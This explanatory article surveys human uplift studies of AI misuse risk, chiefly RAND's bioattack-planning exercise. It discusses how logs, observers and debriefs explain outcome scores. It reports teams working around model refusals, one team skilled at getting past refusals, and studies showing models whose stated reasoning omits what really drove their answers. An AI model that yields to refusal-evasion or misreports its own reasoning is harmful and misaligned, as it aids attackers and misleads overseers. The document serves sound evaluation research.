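# Observing how attack-planning teams use AI in misuse-risk studies

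## Attack-planning teams, outcome scores and process evidence

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give participants a task and compare those who have the AI system (the AI arm) with those who have only ordinary resources such as the internet (the control arm). In misuse research, the task stands in for something a criminal or terrorist might attempt, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the aim as finding out whether people can perform malicious tasks better with AI than without it. The results increasingly inform decisions about whether to release an AI system and under what safeguards.

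Uplift is the improvement in people's performance from access to an AI system, compared with access to other resources such as the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such experiments, lists several rival meanings. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has used the term for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help to bad actors, and OpenAI for differences between one version of a model and the next. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, for which they interviewed 16 practitioners who run these studies, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the name a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement. A claim of uplift is therefore hard to interpret until its author says who received the help, for which task, and compared with what.

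### Why some studies use teams, and why they take weeks

Researchers cannot let participants carry out an attack, so in many misuse studies the written plan is the furthest point they can observe. Planning is also slow, because a group has to settle on an approach, discover what it does not know and start again when an idea fails, and each choice limits the next. Someone who answers test questions for an hour never gets far enough for advice to save or waste a week. Role-play adds an objective and a limited budget, which force participants to make trade-offs as well as collect facts. In RAND's exercise, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), three-person teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member.

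Whether to study teams or individuals depends on the threat model, meaning the researchers' account of who the attacker is and what resources that attacker has. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had lone actors in mind, so they kept the ten participants in their pilot study apart. They recommend studying people working together if the concern is groups or institutions. They also distinguish help with knowledge from help with practical skill, and a planning exercise can measure only help with knowledge.

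### How a plan becomes an outcome score

An outcome score is the rating that experts give to a team's finished plan or, in studies with a practical task, the record of whether participants completed it. At RAND, four biology experts and four security experts rated each plan on a 9-point scale, where 1 meant unworkable and 9 meant flawless. They scored alone, met to argue over their differences, and scored again. Mouton and colleagues then combined biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O) into one "viability" score, using the geometric mean:

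viability = √(B × O)

The formula penalises lopsided plans. A plan with invented ratings of 9 and 1 scores √(9 × 1) = 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. This makes sense if a plan fails whenever either half fails.

A more recent study, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, scored plans in finer detail. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, collected plans from 527 participants who worked for one or two days on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. Experts rated each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and probability of success, and also judged the plan as a whole, without knowing whether its author had used AI. Every plan received at least two technical and two operational reviews. If reviewers disagreed by at least three points on an 11-point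 scale, or at least 30 points on a percentage, another expert joined them. The researchers then averaged the ratings. They had decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for people who wrote a plan from scratch with AI and for people who used AI to revise an earlier plan.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody executed the plans, so the experts' ratings are forecasts of what would happen, however careful the procedure.

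### What the score leaves out

Team exercises produce few scores because the members of a team share one result. RAND's twelve main teams had 36 people but produced twelve plans, and so twelve data points. By comparison, the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median sample of 110 participants.

Teams also differ a great deal. Mouton and colleagues judged that differences in their teams' backgrounds, skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to AI. Random assignment evens out such differences across a large number of teams, but with only a handful, the arm that happens to get the strongest team gains an advantage unrelated to AI.

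An outcome score also compresses many decisions into one number. Under RAND's formula, a plan rated 9 and 1 gets the same score as a plan rated 3 and 3, although the first team solved half of its problem and the second solved neither half. The score doesn't show how long each decision took, either. An AI system might save a team three days on one decision and delay it by three days on another, when members have to check a doubtful answer, and the final rating would look as though AI had made no difference. Rating each stage separately, as Gupta and colleagues did, helps to locate the strong and weak parts of a plan, but reviewers still see only what the author wrote down, not the options the author considered and dropped or where the ideas came from.

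### Why a null result is not evidence of no effect

A null result is a comparison that finds no statistically significant difference between the arms. This can happen because AI made no difference or because the study was too small to detect the difference it made. The confidence interval helps to tell these cases apart. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data.

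In an invented example, six teams work with AI and six without, and experts rate their plans on a 9-point scale. Scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the AI arm comes out 0.2 points ahead. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to +1.7, so AI may have made the plans considerably worse, considerably better, or neither. In a study of this size, the gap would have to exceed about 1.5 points to be statistically significant.

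Now suppose, in another invented example, that each arm has 150 teams, with the same 0.2-point lead and the same spread. The interval shrinks to between −0.07 and +0.47. This is still a null result, because the interval includes zero. But if the experts had agreed beforehand that a change of less than half a point would not matter, the researchers could now say that any average effect is probably too small to matter. Statisticians call a formal version of this check an equivalence test, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering one when researchers expect a null or small effect. A study this large would be difficult to run, because 300 three-person teams could put in up to 72,000 hours of work at RAND's ceiling of 80 hours per member.

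Real trials run into the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory tasks. In the AI arm, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% in the control arm, a ratio of 0.79. Its confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large drop in success and a more than twofold rise. The researchers describe the trial as underpowered, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they broke the tasks into smaller steps, the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 they monitored. The main result still stands, but "AI had no effect" would be a poor summary of it.

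### Process evidence

Process evidence consists of records of how people did the work, as distinct from how good the result was. In team exercises it takes four main forms:

- Usage logs are time-stamped records of prompts, responses, files and searches. If the AI system is an agent, meaning that it can act on a computer as well as answer questions, the log also covers its actions.
- Observer notes are what researchers write down while watching a team.
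- Debriefs are structured interviews, during or after the exercise, in which team members explain how they worked.
- Coded planning steps are an analyst's product. The analyst divides a team's work into units, such as single decisions or sub-problems, and marks which of them drew on AI and in what way.

The four overlap, since an analyst who codes planning steps usually works from the other three. They also differ in what they can establish. A log, for instance, preserves the exact wording of a question but not the team conversation that led to it.

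An example from the Los Alamos pilot illustrates what such records add. While designing the study, Romero-Severson and colleagues watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on laboratory equipment that had no red button. A pass or fail mark would at most have recorded the resulting confusion as a failure. The observers could see what caused the confusion, and the researchers switched to a different model, which seemed to fix the problem.

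Researchers disagree about how much weight this kind of evidence should carry. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos call observations of people using AI a "co-equal outcome" alongside the quantitative results. They argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because participants vary too much and success is too hard to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is much stricter about statistics. It calls for a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, and recommends chat logs, screen recordings and interviews as a complement that explains how and why a result came about. Romero-Severson and colleagues' position is persuasive when the aim is to learn how AI helps or misleads people. It is weaker when the aim is to decide whether a system adds too much risk to release, because that decision depends on the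 size of the effect, which cannot be estimated precisely from ten participants, however extensive the notes about them.

### Two kinds of testing that resemble it

Testers search transcripts for harmful outputs, or try to provoke them, to see whether the model will produce dangerous material. An analyst of process evidence may read the same transcripts to learn what the team did with the AI's answers. When something the AI supplied enters a team's decision or plan, this is called uptake. A team can ignore an alarming answer or build its whole plan on a harmless one.

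The Amazon study shows how far process evidence and outcome scores can diverge. Gupta and colleagues ran a keyword check for technical instruction in participants' conversations with the model. Across the four weapon domains, between 96% and 97.8% of the AI-assisted cases contained at least one conversation that met the test, but the researchers found material uplift only in the radiological domain. The presence of technical instruction did not by itself predict where plans would improve by the required margin.

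Researchers can also test the model without people, usually on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but Paskov and colleagues point out that they often neglect how a system interacts with its users. A high score indicates that the model can correctly answer a well-posed question, but not whether a novice would think to ask that question or would recognise a wrong answer. To find that out, researchers can look at records of people at work.

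### Three questions, in rising order of difficulty

Process evidence can most easily show which tools a team used, when, and for which parts of the plan. This information helps researchers interpret the outcome score, because the comparison between arms may not be the one they intended. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, that control participants may encounter AI through search engines or use commercial chatbots after hours. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to occasional use of AI tools, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Teams in the AI arm may also hardly use the system, in which case a null result is weak evidence about what the system could do for a team that relied on it.

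It is harder to explain the score. If two arms score the same, the AI system may have offered nothing beyond what a web search provided, or it may have offered good advice that teams distrusted. It may also have helped with steps that the experts' rating scale barely measured. Logs and debriefs would look different in each case, so they can provide evidence against some of these explanations, though more than one will often remain plausible. Interpreting these records is easier if researchers write down the possible explanations beforehand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state how they expect AI to affect the outcome and to list ways in which it might fail to, such as non-adoption or reduced effort. It calls null results "uninterpretable" without such a theory.

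The hardest question is what AI caused. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in average scores to AI access, if they ran the experiment properly and had enough teams. They still can't tell from the scores which use of AI produced the difference, or whether AI changed a particular team's plan. For example, a team might ask the AI system how to divide its budget and adopt the suggested split the next day. From the log, researchers can be fairly sure that the suggestion came first and that the plan matches it. But the team might have chosen the same split after a short web search, in which case the AI system supplied the split but didn't change the decision. Because researchers can't rerun the week without AI, they need a substitute comparison to support a causal claim, such as similar teams that faced the same decision without AI, or notes from before the exchange that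 show the team was leaning toward a different decision.

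## Team exercises that recorded how AI was used

RAND's exercise appears to have produced the most detailed public account of how attack-planning teams used AI. Mouton and colleagues kept the teams' chats with the AI models, interviewed the teams, and used both to interpret the scores. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the scores are no guide to what current systems can do. The study is still useful because it shows how logs and interviews can help explain a null result, and what they leave unexplained.

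### How RAND set up the exercise

The researchers wrote four fictional scenarios, each with an attacker, an aim, a location and a fixed set of resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to help its political allies, and a private military company. Three teams worked separately on each scenario. All three had the internet, and two also had a large language model, LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. Mouton and colleagues did not name the models because they did not want readers to draw conclusions about particular products from single examples.

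A typical team of three was meant to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models well. During the seven-week exercise, teams could use English-language sources online, but not the dark web or printed material. Teams assigned a model could use it only through a custom chat interface, so the chat logs should cover every exchange between a team and its assigned model.

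Four of the eight judges were rating work by people from organisations they were connected to. Two worked at RAND, and two had ties to Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that supplied the participants who did not come from RAND.

### The scores

These are the viability scores for the twelve main teams:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
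| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with AI averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The teams using model A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and those using model B scored 0.56 points below them (p = 0.25). No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins.

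The twelve scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of AI, so they are compatible with either a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm.

Because the control arm had only four teams, one team's approach could also change the comparison considerably. The internet-only team in scenario 4 used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise. No other team did this, and Mouton and colleagues suspect that the team underperformed. Scenario 4 is also the only one in which both AI teams beat the internet-only team. Without it, the AI teams' deficit would grow from 0.22 to 0.57 points, though this figure is only an illustration, since researchers shouldn't drop a scenario after seeing the scores.

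### How many teams would have been enough

Mouton and colleagues write that their study could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that a sample ten times larger would be needed to detect a difference of 0.22. Ten times is too few. The precision of an average improves with the square root of the sample size, so a study needs four times as many teams to detect an effect half as large. To get from 1.0 to 0.22, the required increase is

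(1.0 / 0.22)² ≈ 21

or about 250 teams instead of twelve. A tenfold increase would bring the detectable difference down only to about 0.32 points (1.0 / √10). The square-root rule is slightly too pessimistic here, because very small studies also face a stricter cutoff for statistical significance. Allowing for that reduces the answer to about 16 times, or nearly 200 teams, which is still well above the published figure.

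The claim that the study could detect a 1.0-point change also overstates its sensitivity. One point is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have been statistically significant. If the true effect were one point, the observed gap would fall below that threshold about half the time. The true effect would have to be around 1.4 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. An exercise with hundreds of teams is impractical, so researchers who want to understand a small difference have to look at how the teams worked.

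### Model A: refusals and a return to search

Model A and the internet alone had near-identical averages, but Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs and conversations with the teams that this was not because the model was about as helpful as a web search. Model A had refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users had gone back to the internet. Most of the model A teams said the same in their debriefs, especially about biology but also about some operational tasks.

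The scenario 3 team found the model hard to use even as a research assistant and "defaulted to using Google instead". The scenario 2 team "had more success using the internet". The scenario 4 team got a fair amount of information from the model but would still "use Google to confirm". The scenario 1 team was somewhat more positive, saying that the model "just saves time" but offered nothing that was not already in the published literature.

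Each member's hours were limited, so a team about to run out could still benefit from saving time by spending it on a difficult part of the plan. A team with hours to spare would finish earlier but receive the same score. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how many hours each team used and how it spent them.

The logs and debriefs show that teams with access to model A still relied on the same sources as the internet-only teams for much of their work, so one would expect similar scores. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models only with safeguards in place.

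### Model B: slow answers and constant checking

Model B was more willing to discuss the task, but it was slow to work with. It tended to return useful material in small pieces, and teams had to work around its safeguards and check its answers. The scenario 2 team reported, "Sometimes it takes 4–5 attempts but eventually it will answer." The scenario 3 team found that "you need to do more fact checking" the longer it worked with the model. The scenario 4 team thought that the model "maybe slowed us down even" and that its answers, once verified, might be "a net neutral".

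The teams' opinions of the model were a poor guide to the quality of their plans. The model B team in scenario 1 said it had successfully obtained the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the twelve. The scenario 4 team was the most critical of the model, yet it was the only model B team to outscore its internet-only counterpart. The model A team in scenario 2 preferred the internet to the model and wrote the best plan of the twelve.

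Team members can tell whether a model answers their questions, but they may not be able to tell whether the answers are correct, particularly in a field they don't know well. A team can also combine sound information into a bad plan. With only four teams per model, each working on a different scenario, these examples can't establish how satisfaction and plan quality are related in general, but they do show that a favourable debrief is not by itself evidence of uplift.

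Mouton and colleagues offer two explanations for model B's lower scores. Teams may have trusted inaccurate answers without checking them against reliable sources, or they may have spent so much time checking that the plan suffered. Both could be true of different teams, or of one team at different stages. The researchers conclude that their data "do not provide sufficient evidence for determining a definitive explanation" and that confirming any causal mechanism would take further research.

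The 0.56-point deficit was not statistically significant, so it may have arisen by chance. Slow answers and extra checking did occur, but the model may not have caused the drop in quality they were meant to explain.

The logs and debriefs also showed how teams divided the work. Mouton and colleagues use two terms from research on business consultants: "centaurs" divide tasks between themselves and the AI system, while "cyborgs" work with the system continuously and mix its contributions with their own. Some of RAND's teams tried to work as cyborgs, but most went back to dividing up the tasks. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of attack planning. Refusals and slow answers seem at least as likely a cause, because it is hard to work continuously with a system that often refuses requests.

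### A gain hidden by a loss

The viability score combines two ratings, and in one case they moved sharply apart. In scenario 3, the team with model A received 4.50 for operational feasibility, compared with 3.00 for the internet-only team. For biological feasibility it received 1.25, the lowest rating of any team, compared with 4.25. The geometric mean turns these ratings into

- model A team: √(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37
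- internet-only team: √(3.00 × 4.25) ≈ 3.57

The model A team did considerably better on one half of the task and much worse on the other, but the viability scores alone make it look simply worse.

The averages show the same pattern, but weakly. The eight AI teams averaged 0.75 points lower than the internet-only teams on biological feasibility (p = 0.37) and 0.31 points higher on operational feasibility (p = 0.41). The most favourable result for AI was model A's lead of 0.88 points in operational feasibility (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues note that they made four comparisons, two models on two ratings, and that a lead in one of them could easily be luck.

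The logs contained no conclusive evidence that knowledge from model A produced this lead. The scenario 3 team's debrief gives even less reason to credit the model, since the team complained that "even on the operational side, it is hard to get much". The team's operational rating may have come from its members' skills or from where they put their effort.

Mouton and colleagues are also inconsistent about the order of events in this team. In their discussion of the biology ratings, they suggest that the team may have neglected biology because it was concentrating on operations. Later they suggest that the team shifted its effort to operations because its biology was confused and mistaken. The order matters because the model's refusals may have shaped the whole plan if the team turned to operations after failing to get help with biology, whereas the weak biology was a side effect of the team's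 strategy if it chose to concentrate on operations from the start. Dated drafts, read alongside the chat log, could show which came first.

### The three extra teams

RAND also ran three teams with unusual mixes of skills, all in scenario 3 and all with AI. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans scored 2.12 with model A and 1.25 with model B, the third-lowest and lowest of all fifteen. The second score is doubtful because the team's published component ratings, 3.00 and 1.25, give 1.94, but the team ranks last either way. AI access evidently did not make up for the missing knowledge, but it may still have helped, which RAND could not rule out without a similar team working without AI.

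The researchers added the third extra team because they saw that the main teams were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at getting past a model's refusals but lacked biological and operational experience. The team used model B and scored 5.24, the highest of the fifteen and 1.67 points above the internet-only team in the same scenario.

Drawing on the chat logs and conversations with the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed the strong biology rating mainly to "diligent reading" and skilful interpretation of the academic literature. They found that the team had not relied on the model for information about its central tactics, and they judged that the team's skill at getting past refusals made no difference to the result. Without the logs and conversations, the score could be taken as evidence that AI is a powerful aid for people who know how to use it.

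This process evidence reverses the natural reading of the score, but it doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. The finding concerns the information behind the main parts of the plan, and the model could have helped in less visible ways, such as by suggesting what to read. The study also had no equally skilled team working without AI, so any firmer conclusion depends on process tracing, which tests the case against rival explanations.

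The evidence that the team did well is stronger than the evidence that it came first. It started and finished later than the others, and only four experts judged its plan, two for biology and two for operations. These experts also skipped the formal discussion and second round of scoring, and that discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 points on average. A similar reduction would lower this team's score to about 4.7, below the 5.11 of the best main team but still far above the 3.57 of the internet-only team in its scenario. The reduction was also more than twice the 0.22-point gap between the main teams with and without AI, so a small change in the judging procedure could affect scores by more than the difference the study was meant to measure.

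Besides the differences in skill that the extra teams illustrate, Mouton and colleagues mention other sources of variation between teams. Members had different deadlines and competing commitments, and some teams decided that their objective was unattainable and settled for a lesser one. To reduce this variation, the researchers suggest giving every team background information and more specific planning guidance in advance, or even initial ideas for the attack. This would make the plans easier to compare, but the exercise could no longer measure how much AI helps with collecting background and choosing an approach, which teams might use it for.

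### RAND's overall conclusion

The report's main conclusion is stronger than its remarks about causes. Mouton and colleagues state that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the language models available in summer 2023, and that the chat logs likewise show no meaningful assistance. The logs are good evidence that these teams got little from these two models, but weaker evidence about the models' capabilities, because model A withheld many answers and the teams didn't always find out whether model B's answers were right. Someone with more time or skill might have got more from the same models. Mouton and colleagues accept much of this elsewhere in the report, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

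### Later exercises

No later exercise is known to combine multi-person teams, weeks of planning and a comparable published account of how the teams used AI. Meta's exercise is the closest in design. Two-person teams planned attacks in six-hour scenarios, and those with AI showed no significant uplift over an internet-only control, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each team had at most twelve person-hours, compared with up to 240 at RAND. Six hours also gave teams little time to try a model, lose patience with it and settle into another way of working, as several of RAND's teams did.

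Other developers and institutes have mostly studied people working alone. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which "groups of 8-10 participants" had up to two days to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. A comparison table by Gupta and colleagues gives 8 to 10 as the number of people in each condition, so these groups may not have been teams. Some participants used a version of the company's Claude model with its safeguards removed. This addresses a weakness of the RAND study, because refusals are an unlikely reason for such a model to give little help. In Gupta and colleagues' table, the AI groups' results were 2.53 times the control group's with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4.

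The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has also reported a large effect. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a protocol is a much narrower task than planning an attack, so this result doesn't contradict RAND's scores, but it is a good reason not to apply RAND's conclusion about capabilities to later models.

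RAND has since taken other approaches. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) carried out a human uplift study on hacking in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Their recommendations include a shared database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity, which would extend the study of AI use from exercises to real incidents. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents instead of human teams in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* An agent's log can record everything the agent did, but not how a group of people would have weighed, misunderstood or ignored its advice.

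The Amazon study has the largest of the newer sets of usage records. Gupta and colleagues call their participants "red teams", though each wrote a plan alone. Those with AI held 6,829 conversations with the model, or about 19 for each AI-assisted plan. Each facilitator oversaw 5 to 15 participants, reviewed the plans at the end of the session, and removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" before the plans went to the judges. This keeps the judging blind, but it also removes participants' own statements about where an idea came from. Researchers who want to trace which AI suggestions ended up in the plans need to keep the unedited versions as well.

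The study also collected pairs of plans from one group, which wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. An analyst could compare the two versions to see what changed, but any improvement might come from either the model or the four extra hours in the second session, because no group revised its plans without AI. The timing of access also seems to matter. In at least one weapon domain, Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant changes in opposite directions, depending on whether participants used AI to write a plan from scratch or to revise one.

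They did not analyse whether participants who used the model more, or used it differently, wrote better plans. They list "why and where" the model helped people write radiological plans from scratch as a high-priority question for follow-up work, which would naturally start with the logged conversations.

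## What logs, observers and debriefs can each establish

The Amazon study's logged conversations could show what participants asked and what the model answered, but not whether anyone read an answer to the end, believed it or repeated it to a colleague. Observers and interviewers can fill some of these gaps, but they also make errors, so an analyst combining the records needs to know where each is likely to be wrong.

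### Usage logs

A usage log preserves the order of events and does not depend on anyone's memory, so it is particularly useful for ruling out the model as the source of an idea. If an idea is in Monday's draft and first appears in the model's output on Tuesday, the model was not its source, provided that the log is complete and nobody used another AI system.

Logs are less informative about teams than about individuals. A team may leave the AI system to one member, who types the questions, skims the answers and tells the others what seems useful. The log then contains one person's questions, and the others may have heard a summary that left out the model's warnings or added that person's opinion. If members share a login, the log doesn't show who was typing, though separate logins would solve that.

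Even when the AI's words appear in the finished plan, the team may not have taken them in. In *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 62 people wrote a public notice with a chatbot, such as an advertisement for a roommate, and were then tested on facts in their own final drafts. They got 306 of 1,187 multiple-choice questions wrong, or about a quarter. Nearly all the facts tested had come from the chatbot.

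Participants recognised 73.7% of the facts they had copied word for word and 74.5% of those that entered the draft in different words, so copying was a poor guide to what they knew. Later editing was a better guide. They recognised 67.7% of the chatbot's facts that they never edited, 76.3% of those they edited once and 79.4% of those they revised repeatedly. Editing may help people remember a fact, or people may edit the facts they already care about.

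Mei and colleagues also recorded far more than an ordinary chat log does, including the mouse's position about ten times a second. Their best model used these data to predict which facts an author would recognise, with a balanced accuracy of about 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. So even a very detailed log leaves much uncertainty about what a person has absorbed. The gap may be smaller in an attack-planning exercise, because three people who argue over a plan for weeks probably examine it more closely than one person who spends about 20 minutes on a notice.

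Some messages seem to show what the user thought of an answer. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, list phrases such as "I understand now" and "Thanks, that solved it" as possible signs of uplift in chatbot conversations. It is useful to search for these phrases, but a user may type one before discovering that the advice was wrong. Silence is also ambiguous, because people stop typing both when they have what they need and when they have given up.

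Recording can change what people type. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to find out whether users knew they were being recorded. Participants who expect an expert to read their prompts may avoid naive questions, which are often the ones a real novice most needs to ask.

### Logs of agents that work for hours

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it starts, such as its instructions, tools and limits. The execution is a loop in which the model chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, and reads the result before choosing the next. This loop may run for thousands of steps, and some agents hand parts of the job to sub-agents. The outputs are the finished work and, in a test, the grade and the reasons for it.

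Each prompt in a chat log records a person's decision to ask something. An agent may work for hours on a single instruction, so its log can be very long but contain few decisions by the team. The log records in detail how the agent produced a document but very little about what the team did with it. Researchers studying teams that use agents therefore also need records of how the team used the agent's output, such as when members opened its files and which passages they moved into the plan.

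Gaps in an agent's log can be hard to spot. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agent's instructions may come from the test, the software around the model and the model's provider, which makes it difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. If the log omits a time limit or a broken tool, an analyst may wrongly attribute the agent's failure to a lack of ability.

In their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on a customer-service test and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Excluding tasks with such low scores would raise any average, so the exclusion is justified only if the tasks were faulty. Kirgis and colleagues checked this by hand, which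 they could not have done from the scores alone.

Nobody can read thousands of long logs in full, so researchers often have a language model search them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used one to analyse 2,184 agent transcripts. Automated searches make mistakes. Dubois and colleagues first tried to find refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed refusals that were phrased differently. They warn that language models sometimes report content that is not in the transcript, or start performing the task in the log instead of assessing it. People therefore have to check a sample of the results, including transcripts in which the search found nothing, to find cases it missed.

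### An agent's stated reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against treating this text as a record of the agent's motives without further checks, because written reasoning often leaves out what determined the answer.

In one of the experiments they review, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern. In another, Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a table of remembered sums.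 When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

These models are old, and the size of the problem is uncertain. Barez and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' warning that tests of this kind can exaggerate it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the measured rate at which agents' actions contradicted their stated conclusions varied about tenfold, depending on whether the researchers searched crudely for phrases or had the agent mark its decision explicitly. The study also found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, and that the failure came earlier, when they drew conclusions that did not follow from their own reasoning.

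An agent's statement of its next action is probably more reliable than the reasoning before it. If an agent writes that it chose a source because the source was thorough, analysts can at least check the log to see whether the agent opened it. They can also test the stated reason by removing it and rerunning the agent from the same point, many times if necessary. They can't do this with a human team, whose members would remember the first attempt.

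### Observers

An observer can record what happens away from the keyboard. Suppose one member reads an answer aloud, another objects, and the team moves on. The log shows a question, an answer and a pause, while the observer's notes show that the team considered and rejected the advice.

Observers can keep free-form field notes or work to a fixed schedule. Field notes suit rare and unexpected events, because the observer can write down anything that seems important. But observers tend to notice what is dramatic or what they came to see. Researchers can't calculate from such notes what share of its time a team spent using the AI system, because they don't know how many routine uses the observer left out.

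With fixed-interval sampling, the observer records each member's activity on a short checklist at set times, perhaps every ten minutes. Researchers can compare the resulting figures across teams, but the method misses most brief events. With ten-minute checks, a two-minute exchange has only a one-in-five chance of being recorded, even if it settles the whole plan. Interval sampling therefore works well alongside field notes, with the checks used to estimate how a team divided its time and the notes used to describe its turning points.

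Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that several observers take notes independently, to reduce individual bias and the risk of missing something important. Independence is essential because the second set of notes adds little if two observers talk over an episode before writing it down. Observers who agree can still be wrong for the same reason, for example if neither could see the operator's screen.

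Observers usually also know which arm they are watching, since a chat window is hard to hide. Someone who expects AI to help may describe a quick decision as efficient in the AI arm and hasty in the control arm. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise observers to record what participants do with the system and not to infer what they think or feel. An observer's expectations are less likely to affect a note such as "the team chose the second option after four minutes" than "the team chose confidently". Researchers can also remove references to AI from written notes or transcripts and give them to a colleague who does not know the arm, though the content may still reveal it.

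People who are being watched may work harder, explain themselves more or be slower to admit confusion. If this happens equally in both arms, the comparison between them may still be sound. A bigger problem is that teams in the AI arm may consult the system more than they otherwise would because they assume the researchers want to see them use it. The observer would then record more reliance on AI than such teams show in ordinary work.

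Researchers can leave participants alone to reduce any feeling of being assessed, as they did in *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), a study of people who conducted simulated interviews with AI assistance. That study relied mainly on debriefs afterwards, supplemented by surveys and logs. This approach loses the in-room notes that would be most useful for studying a team. A planning exercise might instead use observers in only some sessions, then compare the logs to check whether teams used AI more when someone was present.

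### What observation added at Los Alamos

A pilot study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, published in December 2025, illustrates both what observers can discover and how they can disturb an experiment. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience in laboratory biology attempted a common three-day procedure that yields a harmless product. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and five to use the internet alone.

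On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. With such small groups, this is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would still produce a split at least this uneven about 52% of the time.

Participants who failed could try again. The article's text lists one more success in the control group on the second attempt, but its results table lists two, which fits the text's own final total of three. According to the table, four of five people with ChatGPT and three of five without it had completed the procedure after two attempts. A final laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the control group. By either measure, the gap had shrunk from two people to one.

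The completion rates are harder to interpret because they reflect help from staff as well as from ChatGPT and the internet. When participants were stuck, an expert offered help, for instance with writing another prompt, and those who reached an impasse received brief guidance before trying again. The researchers did this so that everyone would get through as much of the procedure as possible, which gave them more to observe.

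This help could have biased the comparison in either direction. Four people in the control group failed the first attempt, compared with two in the ChatGPT group, so the control group had more chances to get guidance, which may have narrowed the gap. But an expert who helps write a prompt may make ChatGPT more useful than it would be to a novice working alone. Because of the help, Romero-Severson and colleagues caution against taking the control group's fairly high success rate at face value.

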